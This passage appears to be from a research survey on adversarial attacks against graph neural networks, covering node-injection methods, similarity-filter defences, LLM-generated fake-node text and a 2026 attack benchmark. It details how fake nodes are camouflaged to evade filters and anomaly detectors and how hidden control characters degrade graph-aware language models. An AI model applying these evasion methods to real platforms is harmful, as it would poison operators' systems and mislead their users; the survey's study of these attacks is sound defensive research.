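This result is weaker than it may seem. With class-only features, all pairs of nodes from different classes are equally dissimilar. If the clean graph has even one edge between classes, the rule also cuts the modification attacker's edges, and the two attacks tie. But in a real graph, a modification attacker can look for a node in another class that resembles the target. Chen and colleagues' experiments support this. With a similarity filter, injection did little or no damage, while modification still changed some predictions.

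The proof also treats a fake node as unlikely to stay similar enough to survive the cut, on the grounds that further optimisation would push its similarity below the threshold. But an attacker can keep the node above the threshold by stopping the optimisation earlier.

### GNNGuard

The filter in those experiments was GNNGuard, which Zhang and Zitnik introduced in 2020. It compares neighbours inside the network, using the representations the model has computed so far. Huijun Wu and colleagues had proposed an older filter in 2019 that deletes edges once, before training. Jin and colleagues tested that older filter against Metattack.

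Chen and colleagues also wrote a faster variant. In each layer, it computes the cosine similarity between a node and each of its neighbours, ignores neighbours at or below a threshold (usually 0.1), and weights the rest by their similarity. Suppose a target has two real neighbours with similarities of 0.6 and 0.3 and a fake one with −0.2. The fake neighbour gets no weight. Before a final rescaling, the real ones get 2/3 and 1/3, and the target's own representation gets 1/3.

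On the clean Cora graph, GNNGuard was 83.6% accurate and an ordinary GCN 85.0%, so the filter reduced accuracy only slightly. GNNGuard averaged 65.0% accuracy and the GCN 36.6% across all of Chen and colleagues' attacks, including those designed to evade GNNGuard. Chen and colleagues chose the thresholds by testing them against PGD, which gave the defence some advantage.

### TDGIA's choice of weakly connected targets

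The leading injection attack at the time was TDGIA, from Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *TDGIA*. It is an evasion attack on many targets at once, and it first decides where to attach the fake nodes. Each possible target v gets the score

λ_v = k₁ / √(deg(v) · d) + k₂ / deg(v)

where d is the number of links allowed per fake node. The first term is roughly the weight that a GCN gives a fake neighbour, and the second is the weight under plain averaging. Both are larger for nodes with few links. Chen and colleagues set k₁ to 0.9 and k₂ to 0.1 in their own version. With 100 links per fake node, a paper with two links then scores 0.114 and a paper with fifty scores 0.015. TDGIA also favours targets that its surrogate still classifies confidently, so it doesn't waste links on nodes that have already changed label.

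TDGIA then optimises the injected nodes' features by minimising max(r + ln p, 0)², where p is the surrogate's probability for the target's original label and r is a constant. A target's loss reaches zero once p falls to e⁻ʳ, so further optimisation is driven by the other targets.

Zou and colleagues tested TDGIA on the citation graph from the KDD Cup 2020 competition, which has 659,574 papers, against the 12 best defences submitted by competitors. Most of these defences removed nodes with close to 100 links, the competition's limit, so Zou and colleagues gave each fake node at most 88. With 500 fake nodes and 50,000 targets, this allowed less than one link per target. They averaged accuracy across the defences, giving more weight to the most robust ones. TDGIA lowered this average from 68.6% to 60.5%, while the competition's best attack lowered it to 64.9% and AFGSM, adapted to evasion, to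 64.7%. Choosing targets by score nearly doubled the damage compared with spreading links evenly.

TDGIA keeps each feature within a permitted range but does not require a fake node to resemble its neighbours. When Chen and colleagues ran it against GNNGuard on Cora, accuracy fell only from 83.6% to 83.4%.

### Rewarding similarity

Chen and colleagues' remedy for the attacker is the harmonious adversarial objective (HAO), which can be added to most injection attacks. The attacker minimises

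L_atk − λ · (1/m) Σ h_w

where m is the number of fake nodes and the sum runs over them. L_atk is the usual attack loss, and h_w is the cosine similarity between fake node w's features and the weighted sum of its neighbours' features. A larger λ makes the fake nodes more similar to their neighbours but leaves less room to mislead the classifier. Chen and colleagues tried values from 0.5 to 8. They did not impose a fixed minimum similarity because ordinary attacks move so far from their neighbours that such a rule would remove every fake edge.

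They tested HAO on six graphs against 38 models, ranging from ordinary GNNs to combinations of several defences. The table shows accuracy under PGD, which here attaches fake nodes to targets at random and optimises only the fake nodes' features. "Best filter" is the most accurate of the similarity filters used without other defences. The last column is for a network that ignores links. The attacker targeted 800 chosen nodes on Aminer and Reddit, and every test node on the other graphs.

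| Graph | Fake nodes | Best filter, no attack | Best filter, PGD | Best filter, PGD with HAO | All models, PGD | All models, PGD with HAO | Links ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 60 | 85.7% | 83.1% | 52.6% | 61.1% | 56.6% | 61.8% |
| Citeseer | 90 | 74.9% | 74.7% | 69.1% | 54.1% | 48.1% | 65.6% |
| Amazon-Computers | 300 | 93.2% | 84.9% | 79.3% | 61.8% | 59.2% | 84.1% |
| Arxiv | 1,500 | 70.8% | 68.2% | 55.4% | 54.2% | 45.1% | 52.5% |
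| Aminer | 150 | 62.8% | 53.2% | 34.6% | 26.1% | 22.2% | 32.8% |
| Reddit | 300 | 94.1% | 92.4% | 56.4% | 62.7% | 57.0% | 70.7% |

HAO lowered the best filter's accuracy by 6 to 36 points. On Cora, Amazon-Computers and Reddit, a classifier that ignored the links would have been more accurate. Adding HAO to TDGIA also lowered the best filter's accuracy, from 83.4% to 57.0% on Cora and from 74.8% to 60.9% on Citeseer.

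The average over all models changed much less, partly because many of them do not filter by similarity, and HAO can weaken attacks on those models. Another of the attacks was a version of Metattack that Chen and colleagues had adapted to inject nodes at test time. On Cora, it lowered the accuracy of RobustGCN, which has no similarity filter, to 63.5% without HAO but only to 69.8% with it.

Chen and colleagues conclude that simple similarity filters are not robust, but filters can still be useful alongside other defences. On Cora, they combined the GNNGuard variant with layer normalisation, which rescales each node's representation, and with training on perturbed features. This model was 83.5% accurate without an attack and between 69% and 78% accurate under the five attacks with HAO. On Aminer, however, the best combined defence's accuracy fell from 67.0% to 39.5% under PGD with HAO.

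The edge budgets were large. On Cora, 60 fake nodes with up to 20 links each could add 1,200 edges, or 23% of the original number, while the average real paper had fewer than four links. HAO compares features but does not disguise a fake node's unusual number of links.

### GANI's ordinary degrees and features

GANI, the poisoning attack on the whole graph described earlier, does keep the number of links realistic, by giving each fake node the degree of a randomly chosen real node, up to twice the average. The fake nodes' features are just common ones, so most of the harm has to come from the choice of neighbours. With 5% fake nodes on Cora, GCN accuracy fell from 83.6% to 77.3%. It was 79.5% when Fang and colleagues kept GANI's links but chose the features at random, and 83.0% when they kept its features but chose the links at random.

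They judged stealth in three ways. The distribution of degrees changed little after the attack, and a two-dimensional plot of the features placed the fake nodes among the real ones. The third test used DOMINANT, a detector that compresses the graph, tries to reconstruct it and flags the nodes it reconstructs worst. It was set to flag as many nodes as there were fakes, and on all four graphs none of the flagged nodes was fake. DOMINANT rated a random fake node as more suspicious than a random real one in only 20% of comparisons on PubMed and 49% on Cora-ML, so it tended to rate the fake nodes as more normal.

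Such a detector is a poor test of this attack, because nodes made from a class's most common features should be easy to reconstruct. A much simpler check for duplicate features would probably expose them, because all fake nodes with the same assigned class have identical features. The 124 or so fake papers on Cora have only seven different sets of words, and the nearly one thousand on PubMed have only three. Fang and colleagues note that the attacker could add some randomness to the features, but they did not test this.

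GANI also remained effective against a similarity filter. When Fang and colleagues applied Huijun Wu and colleagues' filter, accuracy on the attacked Cora graph rose by only about one point, to 78.4%. A likely reason is that the most common words in one class also appear in many papers from other classes.

### Imitating whole neighbourhoods

In *Adversarial Camouflage for Node Injection Attack on Graphs*, Tao, Cao and colleagues (2022) define stealth more broadly. They compare each fake node's ego network, meaning the node and everything within two steps of it, with those of real nodes. Their method, CANA, trains a second neural network to tell them apart, while the attacker learns to fool both this network and the classifier. Another loss term keeps the fake nodes different from one another, which would prevent the duplicates that GANI produces.

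Tao and colleagues first tested how easily anomaly detectors could find the fake nodes from existing attacks. On a graph of Amazon products, five standard detectors found on average 98% of the nodes injected by G-NIA, the same team's earlier attack, and 91% when G-NIA used HAO. G-NIA made the classifier mislabel about 99% of targets when no detector was used, but only about 20% after the detectors removed suspicious nodes.

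The next table gives the share of targets misclassified, averaged over the five detectors and two defended classifiers, one of them GNNGuard. This share includes targets that were misclassified even without an attack. All the attacks are evasion attacks with one fake node per target.

| Graph | No attack | G-NIA | G-NIA with HAO | G-NIA with CANA | PGD | PGD with HAO | PGD with CANA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
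| Amazon products | 23.8% | 25.5% | 25.0% | 50.9% | 35.5% | 31.6% | 40.3% |
| Reddit | 10.3% | 11.7% | 9.7% | 43.1% | 14.8% | 18.9% | 39.5% |
| Arxiv | 30.8% | 32.5% | 34.1% | 35.4% | 34.1% | 50.8% | 53.7% |

CANA gave the highest average in every case, though it only narrowly beat HAO on Arxiv. HAO did better against the kind of defence it was designed for. Against GNNGuard on Reddit, PGD with HAO made the classifier mislabel 52.2% of targets, compared with 34.8% for PGD with CANA. So a fake node can resemble its neighbours without looking normal in the graph as a whole, and vice versa.

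On the Amazon graph, adding HAO to TDGIA nearly tripled the average distance between a fake node's features and those of its neighbours. This may be because HAO uses cosine similarity, which depends only on direction, so an attacker can match the neighbours' direction while making the features much larger. CANA lowered this distance. It also did best on Tao and colleagues' own measure of stealth, which compares the mean and spread of ego-network representations, but that measure is close to what CANA optimises.

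*JANUS* (2025), which presents a black-box evasion attack, argues that measures such as HAO's similarity and GANI's degrees only approximate real data. It also argues that several fake nodes can each look normal yet form an odd pattern together. GANI's repeated feature sets are an example of such a pattern.

To make each fake node look real, the attack minimises the optimal-transport distance between the node's features and those of well-connected real nodes near the target. This distance is the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into another. For a single fake node, the formula as printed reduces to the squared distance to the closest of those real nodes.

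For the wider pattern, a discriminator like CANA's evaluates the altered graph, which pushes the generator towards realistic structures. The attacker also feeds a short code into the generator, and another network has to recover the code from the result. This pushes different codes to produce recognisably different structures. The generator is also steered towards links to the target's existing neighbours, because the resulting triangles look natural. *JANUS* reports stronger attacks and better stealth than earlier methods on several standard graphs.

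LiSA's fake nodes might also get past a similarity filter, since they need embeddings similar to the target's to be recommended at all.

### When real neighbours differ

A similarity filter relies on real neighbours resembling each other. In a marketplace graph whose edges join buyers to sellers, it could remove most of the genuine links. In fraud detection, it could remove the links that reveal the fraud if fraudsters mainly deal with ordinary customers, because those links would join dissimilar accounts.

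Chen and colleagues ran tests on two graphs, Chameleon and Squirrel, in which only about a quarter of links join nodes with the same label. Without an attack, the best similarity filter was 61.9% accurate on Chameleon, compared with 65.2% for the best model in a broader group of robust GNNs. On Squirrel, the figures were 37.3% and 43.9%. The gap on Cora was 0.3 points, which suggests that filtering reduces accuracy more when neighbours have different labels. But the models differ in other ways, and gaps of three to four points also appeared on Reddit and Aminer, where most neighbours share a label.

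These two graphs are also a weak test of the problem, because the filters compare features, not labels. By Chen and colleagues' measure, the average feature similarity between a node and its neighbours is 0.62 on Chameleon and 0.58 on Squirrel, about the same as Cora's 0.59. A filter may therefore keep most of the links even though they join different classes. To measure the harm properly, one would need to train the same model with and without the filter on a graph where neighbours have dissimilar features.

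HAO still helped the attacker get past the filters on Chameleon, where PGD lowered the best filter's accuracy to 52.8% with HAO but had no effect without it. Averaged over all models, however, PGD did less damage with HAO, leaving accuracy at 38.0% instead of 33.2%. Tao and colleagues argue that CANA suits such graphs better because it learns from real nodes how similar neighbours should be, but they did not test it on any.

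## Fake nodes that must contain real text

HAO and CANA make a fake node's features look realistic, but the attacker still chooses those features directly. On a real platform, the attacker posts a profile, a review or a paper, and the operator's software turns the text into features. The attacker therefore needs text that produces the chosen features, and such text may not exist.

### From a vector back to a text

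The difficulty of finding text that matches a fake node's features depends on the encoder, the software that turns text into features. The simplest encoder, a bag of words, records whether each word is present, as in Cora, so a feature vector lists which words the text must use and which it must avoid. Some text will always match the vector, though it may not make sense.

Language-model encoders are harder to control. They turn a text into hundreds of continuous values, none of which has a clear meaning on its own. The encoder GTR, for example, scales every vector to length 1, so all vectors lie on the surface of a sphere. Readable texts occupy only a small part of that surface, and an attack that optimises the vector freely will usually end up outside it. The attacker also has to guess which encoder the operator uses.

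*Intruding with Words* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2024) was the first study of injection attacks in which the fake nodes contain text instead of feature vectors. All its attacks are evasion attacks on models trained without the test nodes. It compares three ways of producing the text.

The first optimises a vector and then converts it to text with Vec2Text, a model that reconstructs text from its embedding. The second prompts GPT-3.5 for text that should confuse a classifier, such as a paper that mixes several topics. The table shows a GCN's accuracy with GTR features. The text columns use the version of Metattack that Chen and colleagues adapted to inject nodes, and the vector column uses the strongest of five injection methods.

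| Graph | No attack | Optimised vectors | Reconstructed text | Reconstructed text, with HAO | Text from GPT-3.5, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 87.2% | 31.1% | 71.4% | 65.8% | 80.8% |
| Citeseer | 75.9% | 21.5% | 69.4% | 65.1% | 73.3% |
| PubMed | 87.9% | 38.3% | 59.0% | 58.6% | 77.5% |

Most of the damage disappeared when the attack had to use text. The embedding of the reconstructed text had an average cosine similarity of only 0.06 to 0.14 with the intended vector. HAO raised this to 0.56 to 0.67 by keeping the vectors closer to those of real texts, but the reconstructed text was still incoherent. On PubMed, accuracy fell by 29 points although the text's embeddings bore almost no similarity to the intended vectors, so much of the harm there probably came from adding nonsense rather than from the planned features.

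### Word lists turned into papers

The third method, WTGIA, targets bag-of-words features. It uses a gradient method based on AFGSM to choose a set of harmful words for each fake node, then has GPT-3.5 or Llama 3 write a text of limited length that contains them. With Llama, the attacker can also block unwanted words during generation. If the text leaves out some of the required words, the attacker asks the model to correct it.

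Lei and colleagues show that a similarity filter hardly limits the choice of words. Suppose the target contains k words from the vocabulary, the fake node may contain m, and the filter requires a cosine similarity above c. If the two texts share a words, their similarity is a/√(mk). The attacker therefore needs just over c√(mk) shared words and can use the rest to point to a different class. With 18 words in each text and a threshold of 0.1, two shared words are enough, which leaves 16 for the attack.

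Readability limits the attack more tightly. Requiring more words makes the attack stronger in theory, but the language models then leave more of them out. On Cora and Citeseer, the attack did the most damage when each text had to include about 50 words, or 10% of the 500-word vocabulary. Asking for text on one of the graph's own topics weakened the attack. GPT-3.5 and the small version of Llama 3 are old, and current models can probably fit more required words into a readable text.

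WTGIA works well only if the operator uses the encoder the attacker expects. In one test on Cora, it lowered a GCN's accuracy from 86.5% to 48.3% with bag-of-words features, but only from 87.2% to 78.2% when the operator encoded the same texts with GTR. Text reconstructed from GTR embeddings transferred even less well to bag-of-words features, which ignore unusual words, and left accuracy at 84.9%.

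The operator can also give the texts to a language model and have it predict the label. On Cora, a language model given the texts of the target and some of its neighbours, but no labelled examples, was 78.6% accurate before the attack and 74.8% after it. Ignoring the neighbours lowered its accuracy on Cora to 67.9%. On PubMed, it was 89.8% accurate without the neighbours, so an operator there could ignore every injected node without losing accuracy.

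### A black-box attack with generated text

In *Navigating the Black Box*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025) have a language model write the fake nodes' text without starting from a vector. They do not call their attack, ATAG-LLM, an evasion attack, but it is one because the victim trains on the clean graph before the attacker adds any nodes. The attacker then adds nodes around one target at a time.

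The attacker can see the graph and its texts but not the victim model or its training labels. This setting fits Jin and colleagues' definition of a black-box attack more closely than most work described as black-box does. The attacker does have the true labels of 10% of the test nodes, none of which are targets, and trains a small surrogate GCN on them.

For each fake node, GPT-4o mini writes six candidate texts that fit the graph's general subject but differ from the target. The attacker keeps the one whose embedding is least similar to the target and its most important neighbours, with the target given 90% of the weight. The attacker uses the surrogate model only to judge which neighbours matter, so the surrogate's errors do less harm than in an attack that follows its gradients.

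Lyu and colleagues ran their tests on two graphs of Amazon products, in which edges join items that customers often buy or view together. Books-History has 41,551 books with descriptions averaging 228 words. Fitness-small has 8,886 products with titles averaging 22 words. The table shows the share of targets misclassified after the attacker added ten fake nodes per target, each with one edge. All targets had been classified correctly before the attack. The filter is EGNNGuard, the GNNGuard variant by Chen and colleagues.

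| Attack | What it injects | Books, GCN | Books, filter | Fitness, GCN | Fitness, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDGIA | Vectors | 42.7% | 18.3% | 40.9% | 4.8% |
| G²A2C | Vectors | 30.4% | 27.5% | 59.4% | 29.7% |
| WTGIA | Text | 19.6% | 13.9% | 10.4% | 3.2% |
| Random text on the subject | Text | 30.9% | 40.0% | 37.4% | 63.0% |
| ATAG-LLM | Text | 33.3% | 40.1% | 85.8% | 91.5% |

ATAG-LLM beat both vector attacks in three of the four columns. An attacker who can inject any vector can also inject the vector of any text, so the vector attacks probably lost because they failed to find good vectors, not because text is inherently more effective. TDGIA relied on a surrogate trained with very few labels, and Lyu and colleagues found that such attacks weaken when the surrogate and the victim learn from different data. WTGIA has the same problem, and its word lists were not designed for the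 BERT encoder used here.

On Books-History, random text on the subject did almost as much damage as ATAG-LLM. With 20 fake nodes, random text did slightly more damage against the GCN, but ATAG-LLM was eight points ahead against the filter. Selecting the text carefully made a large difference only for the short product titles.

The filter is meant to remove dissimilar neighbours, but it made both generated-text attacks more effective. This may be because BERT tends to give all texts fairly similar embeddings, so few fake edges fell below the similarity threshold.

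When the fake nodes could not link to the target, ATAG-LLM's success rate against the GCN fell to 20.3% on Books-History and 43.5% on Fitness-small. Even the direct attack would be hard to carry out on Amazon, because the attacker would have to get real or fake customers to buy or view each fake product together with the target.

### GNNs with language-model features

Operators can also use language models to produce better features for an ordinary GNN. In *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, Ma, Wang and Yan (2026) combined eight such language models with three GNNs, trained the 24 resulting models on poisoned graphs, and compared them with the same GNNs using older features such as bags of words. Six of their attacks change edges between existing nodes, three rewrite existing texts, and none injects nodes.

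The next table shows a GCN's accuracy before and after Metattack changed 20% of the edges. TAPE, one of the two most robust encoders overall, has GPT-3.5 write explanations of each text and trains a smaller language model on the texts and explanations.

| Graph | Older features, no attack | Older features, Metattack | TAPE, no attack | TAPE, Metattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.0% | 74.6% | 81.7% | 78.0% |
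| PubMed | 86.2% | 74.1% | 93.1% | 84.9% |
| Amazon products (sample) | 66.0% | 63.8% | 85.9% | 84.3% |
| Computer science papers from 2023 on (sample) | 57.7% | 51.0% | 74.5% | 71.3% |

Yuhang Ma and colleagues conclude that language-model features make GNNs much more robust. TAPE reduced the damage on every graph, but most of its lead on the last two existed before the attack. On the Amazon graph, its lead was 19.9 points without an attack and 20.5 with one.

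Not every encoder helped on the graph of 2023 papers, which was included because language models may have seen the older data sets, with their labels, during training. Five of the eight encoders lost a larger share of their accuracy to Metattack than the older features did when the GNN was a graph attention network. Under Nettack, with five changes per target, six of the eight lost a larger share. Only TAPE and E5-Large, the two most robust encoders, did better than the older features in both tests.

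They are probably robust because their features separate the classes well even without the links. On PubMed, 92% of a paper's nearest neighbours by TAPE features had the same label as the paper, compared with 76% for the older features. GraphSAGE, which keeps a node's own features separate from its neighbours', was also the most robust of the three GNNs.

The experiments appear to use the same altered graphs against every encoder, so the attacker did not tailor the changes to the language-model features. An attacker who trained the surrogate on those features might do more damage. *Trustworthy GNNs with LLMs* (2025), a review, also reports that accuracy still falls significantly when an attacker changes a large share of the edges.

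Rewriting the texts lowered accuracy less than changing the edges did, but doing both could lower it further. On PubMed, a GCN with E5-Large features was 84.7% accurate after Metattack and 77.1% accurate when the attacker also paraphrased the training texts. As a defence, Yuhang Ma and colleagues deleted edges between nodes with dissimilar language-model features. This raised TAPE's accuracy on PubMed under Metattack from 84.9% to 94.2%, slightly above its accuracy on the clean graph, although the attack was not designed to evade the filter.

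### Injection poisoning with borrowed features

*GRAPHTEXTACK* (Ma, Trivedi and Koutra, 2025) tests injection poisoning on GNNs with language-model features. The attack tries to lower accuracy across the whole graph. It uses an evolutionary search to choose each fake node's links and class, then samples features from real nodes of that class. If this means copying a real node's whole vector, the attacker can get text that matches the vector by copying that node's text, which gives the same vector with any encoder, but a check for duplicates would easily find the copy.

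The attacker scores each candidate by querying an already trained model. The score rises with the fake node's centrality in the graph and with the average change in the model's confidence at nearby nodes. A change in either direction counts, so a fake node that makes the model more certain of correct labels can also score well. The victim then trains on the altered graph.

With 5% fake nodes, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 62.0% on Cora and from 71.7% to 42.1% on PubMed. Language-model features therefore don't protect a GNN from injection poisoning, but the search accounted for only part of these drops. A simple baseline that favours links to high-degree nodes already lowered accuracy to 51.0% on PubMed. GraphTextack beat the best rival by at most about one point on any of the five graphs, and WTGIA did slightly better on one. The fake nodes also have labels in the formulas, so false labels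 may account for part of the damage, as with NIPA.

### Language models that read the graph

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* tests two models, LLaGA and GraphPrompter, in which a language model itself predicts the label. A small network called a projector turns information about the graph into input for the language model, whose weights stay fixed. LLaGA lists the target's neighbourhood as a fixed-length sequence and fills empty places with placeholders. GraphPrompter combines the target's text with the output of a GNN.

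The projector was retrained on the altered graph for poisoning and left unchanged for evasion. The table shows LLaGA's accuracy under Metattack, which changed 10% of the edges, and under a second attack that puts several high-degree nodes into the empty places.

| Graph | No attack | Metattack, poisoning | Metattack, evasion | Filled places, poisoning | Filled places, evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
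| Cora | 89% | 79% | 44% | 82% | 30% |
| Citeseer | 71% | 63% | 50% | 62% | 24% |
| PubMed | 90% | 89% | 73% | 81% | 76% |

Evasion did more damage than poisoning in every case, whereas Metattack on a GCN did more damage through poisoning. Retraining probably teaches LLaGA's projector to rely less on the altered links and more on the target's own text.

In the study's second attack, labeled "node injection," the attacker adds links to distant or high-degree nodes already in the graph. That is a modification attack under this report's definitions, so the study does not test injection poisoning.

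GraphPrompter usually lost less accuracy than LLaGA when the attacker changed edges. *TrustGLM* (2025) reports that a different edge attack, used for evasion on a product graph, lowered GraphPrompter's accuracy by only 0.98%. Both models were more vulnerable to changes in the text. Hidden control characters, which reorder the stored characters without changing how the text looks on screen, lowered LLaGA's accuracy on Citeseer to 46% when used for poisoning and to 20% when used for evasion.

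Li, Zheng and colleagues (*S-GAP*, 2026) injected new nodes with generated text into the graphs given to LLaGA and two similar models, but only as evasion. Each target got one fake node with at most two edges. Among targets classified correctly beforehand, ATAG-LLM changed 1.9% of LLaGA's predictions on Cora, and WTGIA changed 2.4%. Li and colleagues' own attack, which uses several language-model agents to plan the text and links together, changed 6.0%. Its highest rate on any model and graph was 12.7%, but every other attack reached at least 8% there, so many of those targets were probably borderline. The same method changed up to 56.9% of predictions when the attacker could rewrite the target's own text and change two of its edges.

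## Do elaborate attacks beat simple ones? The 2026 benchmark

Random baselines have several times come close to optimised attacks, including NIPA and ATAG-LLM. Most of these comparisons come from the designers of the more elaborate attack. In May 2026, Ngo and colleagues published a benchmark that ran seven attacks under one set of rules, each as both evasion and poisoning. They are not entirely neutral either, since four of the five researchers also designed GOttack, one of the attacks they tested.

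### What the benchmark ran

The benchmark covers Nettack, GOttack, four other published attacks and a simple baseline called L1D-RND. GOttack searches a shortlist of Nettack's candidate edges. FGA changes the edge with the largest gradient. PGD optimises all edges as continuous values, and PR-BCD does the same for a random block of edges at a time. SGA searches only a small subgraph around the target.

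All seven attacks change edges between existing nodes, and a smaller test covers changes to features. The benchmark includes no injection attacks. It also lets the attacker change the target's own edges, so it does not measure indirect attacks separately. According to Ngo and colleagues, the older Graph Robustness Benchmark leaves out poisoning, so neither tests injection poisoning.

The victims were four ordinary GNNs and nine defended ones. The graphs were Cora, Citeseer, PubMed, a citation graph of 169,343 papers called Arxiv, and Chameleon and Squirrel, where most links join nodes with different labels. On all but Arxiv, the procedure was as follows:

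1. Split the nodes at random into 10% for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing, and repeat this five times.
2. For each split, try many settings for every victim and surrogate on the clean graph (2,187 for the GCN victim) and keep the most accurate on the validation nodes.
3. Train the victim three times and choose 50 targets each time from the test nodes it classifies correctly. These are the ten with the most neighbours, the ten with the fewest, the ten with the widest margins, the ten with the narrowest and ten at random.
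4. Attack each target separately with one to five changes, then score it before and after retraining.

This took 453,461 training runs, more than three quarters of them for choosing settings.

### What was wrong with earlier comparisons

Ngo and colleagues found that earlier papers often fixed the victim model's settings in advance, tested new attacks under better conditions than competing attacks, and chose too few high-degree targets. The PR-BCD paper did not compare its attack with Nettack or FGA, even on small graphs, and FGA's evaluation code was never released.

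Tuning the models changed misclassification rates by 5.2 percentage points on average, and by as much as 19. Choosing some targets by degree lowered the rates by 9.8 points on average and by 15 on PubMed. Even without a defence, the attacks succeeded on only 5% to 28% of the highest-degree targets.

The last result depends partly on the budget. Nettack succeeded on nearly all high-degree targets when its budget grew with their degree. Such nodes therefore take more changes to attack, but they are not safe from an attacker who can make that many.

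### Which attacks came first

The table shows the percentage of targets misclassified after one edge change and retraining. All the targets were classified correctly before the change. The defended model is GNNGuard on the three citation graphs and RUNG on the other two. RUNG gives less weight to edges between very different nodes.

| Graph | GCN, Nettack | GCN, best published attack | GCN, L1D-RND | Defended, Nettack | Defended, best published attack | Defended, L1D-RND |
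|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 33.5 | 33.5 | 15.5 | 7.5 | 10.3 | 6.9 |
| Citeseer | 36.4 | 36.4 | 16.3 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| PubMed | 34.1 | 35.6 | 9.7 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 6.5 |
| Squirrel | 2.8 | 70.3 | 34.7 | 6.5 | 20.5 | 11.3 |
| Chameleon | 7.9 | 66.4 | 35.6 | 7.3 | 16.4 | 12.0 |

Nettack, tied with FGA as the oldest attack in the comparison, was the strongest overall on the citation graphs. With two to five changes, it won 36 of 48 evasion comparisons against undefended models. PR-BCD did better against a GCN on Cora and Citeseer, but its surrogate was also a GCN, and it lost this advantage against other models. On Squirrel and Chameleon, Nettack hardly worked and FGA had the best average rank.

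Only SGA, PR-BCD and L1D-RND finished on Arxiv within the 120-hour limit. Nettack needed about 21 minutes per target there, even for a single change. With five changes and retraining, SGA made a GCN misclassify 58.7% of targets, compared with 39.3% for PR-BCD and 38.7% for L1D-RND.

Some of the damage to the defended models may come from retraining itself. RUNG misclassified only 0.3% of targets on Squirrel and Chameleon when Nettack was used for evasion, but about 7% after retraining. The protocol doesn't include retraining on the unaltered graph, which would show how many of these errors the attack caused.

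### How L1D-RND works

For each change, L1D-RND decides at random whether to add or remove an edge. To add one, it draws a random sample of nodes not linked to the target and links the target to the one with the most neighbours. To remove one, it samples the target's original neighbours and cuts the link to the one with the highest influence score. A node's influence score is the sum of its own feature values and those of its neighbours. L1D-RND needs no labels, model or gradients. It took about two seconds to attack 50 PubMed targets with one change each, while Nettack took seven minutes.

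Against an undefended GCN on the citation graphs, L1D-RND came last at every budget. This makes sense because a GCN gives little weight to neighbours with many links. Against the defended model GRAND, however, L1D-RND did the most damage in 26 of 30 comparisons and had an average rank of 1.13, well ahead of Nettack.

GRAND trains on copies of the graph with some nodes randomly masked and learns to make similar predictions across the copies. It also combines features from up to eight steps away, so a link to a high-degree node may bring in features from much of the graph. Linking to a high-degree node seems to matter, since L1D-RND beat completely random edge changes by 13.4 points on average against GRAND.

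This advantage over Nettack does not hold against most other defences. L1D-RND had the second-best average rank against GARNET and came second to Nettack against GCORN and RUNG, but it came last against ElasticGNN and the similarity filter by Huijun Wu and colleagues. Ngo and colleagues report that L1D-RND won 37 of 90 comparisons across three defended models, but GRAND probably accounts for 26 of those wins. Nettack had the best average rank across eight defences.

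The GRAND result may also be due more to Nettack's surrogate than to L1D-RND. Nettack planned its changes on a GCN, and they may transfer badly to GRAND, which combines features very differently. An attacker with a GRAND surrogate might do better.

### Injecting nodes after a single query

*PEANUT*, from March 2026, describes an evasion attack that injects nodes without a surrogate model or repeated optimisation. The attack is meant to lower accuracy across the whole graph. The attacker queries the victim model once and receives a table Z of every node's class scores.

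The fake nodes have zero for every feature, so they can only pass on the features of real nodes. Let B hold the weights of the links between real and fake nodes. In a two-layer linear GCN, the attack changes the real nodes' scores by BBᵀXW. The attacker does not know XW, so the attack uses Z in its place and solves

maximise ‖BBᵀZ‖² subject to ‖B‖² ≤ Δ²

The solution is B = Δuvᵀ, where u is the leading eigenvector of ZZᵀ and v is any vector of length 1. The attack then sets negative weights to zero. If v has equal entries, every fake node has the same pattern of links. In the linear model, every real node receives the same mixture of features, scaled by its own link weight, which pushes all the predictions in one direction.

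The results on Cora fit this explanation. With 10% fake nodes, the accuracy of Wu and colleagues' linear model fell from 86.9% to 28.2%, and its F1 score, which weights every class equally, from 86.3% to 7.2%. A classifier that assigned almost every paper to the largest class would score about the same.

The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each attack removed. "Random weights" uses the same kind of fake nodes but draws the link weights at random. ATDGIA is Chen and colleagues' variant of TDGIA.

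| Graph | Fake nodes | ATDGIA | G²A2C | Eigenvector weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1% | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Cora | 10% | 37.9 | 19.7 | 58.7 | 56.4 |
| Citeseer | 10% | 25.8 | 4.7 | 30.3 | 23.9 |
| PubMed | 1% | 0.8 | 13.3 | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| PubMed | 10% | 18.6 | 29.5 | 42.1 | 38.5 |

Random weights did nearly as much damage as the eigenvector, and slightly more with 1% fake nodes. Most of the attack's strength therefore comes from fractional links. The budget limits the sum of the squared weights, so on Cora, 27 fake nodes can have at most 132 ordinary links in total. If the attacker spreads the same budget evenly over all 73,116 possible links, each link has a weight of about 0.04, but the weights add up to about 3,100. PoisonProbe gained from fractional words in the same way.

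An operator could block these links by accepting only weights of 0 and 1. *PEANUT* acknowledges that filtering the input would prevent the worst effects, but it also describes a version with whole links. Fake nodes with no features would also be easy to detect. The attacker must see the model's scores for every node, which few sites would publish.

### A formula for the worst feature changes

In *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026) also replace the search with a formula. Their October 2026 attack, SepAttack, alters the features of existing nodes without injecting new ones. It needs the weights of a trained model but no gradients. The experiments appear to test evasion, although Mafi and colleagues list the attack as suitable for poisoning too.

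For a linear GCN with L layers, the attacker looks for the feature changes ΔX that move the scores furthest:

maximise ‖ÂᴸΔXW‖² subject to ‖ΔX‖² ≤ γ

The solution changes every node's features in the same direction, the one that W amplifies most. The size of each node's change is proportional to √d, where d is its number of neighbours plus one, so a node with 15 neighbours changes twice as much as a node with three. The "separation" is between the graph, which alone determines how much each node changes, and the weights, which alone determine which features change.

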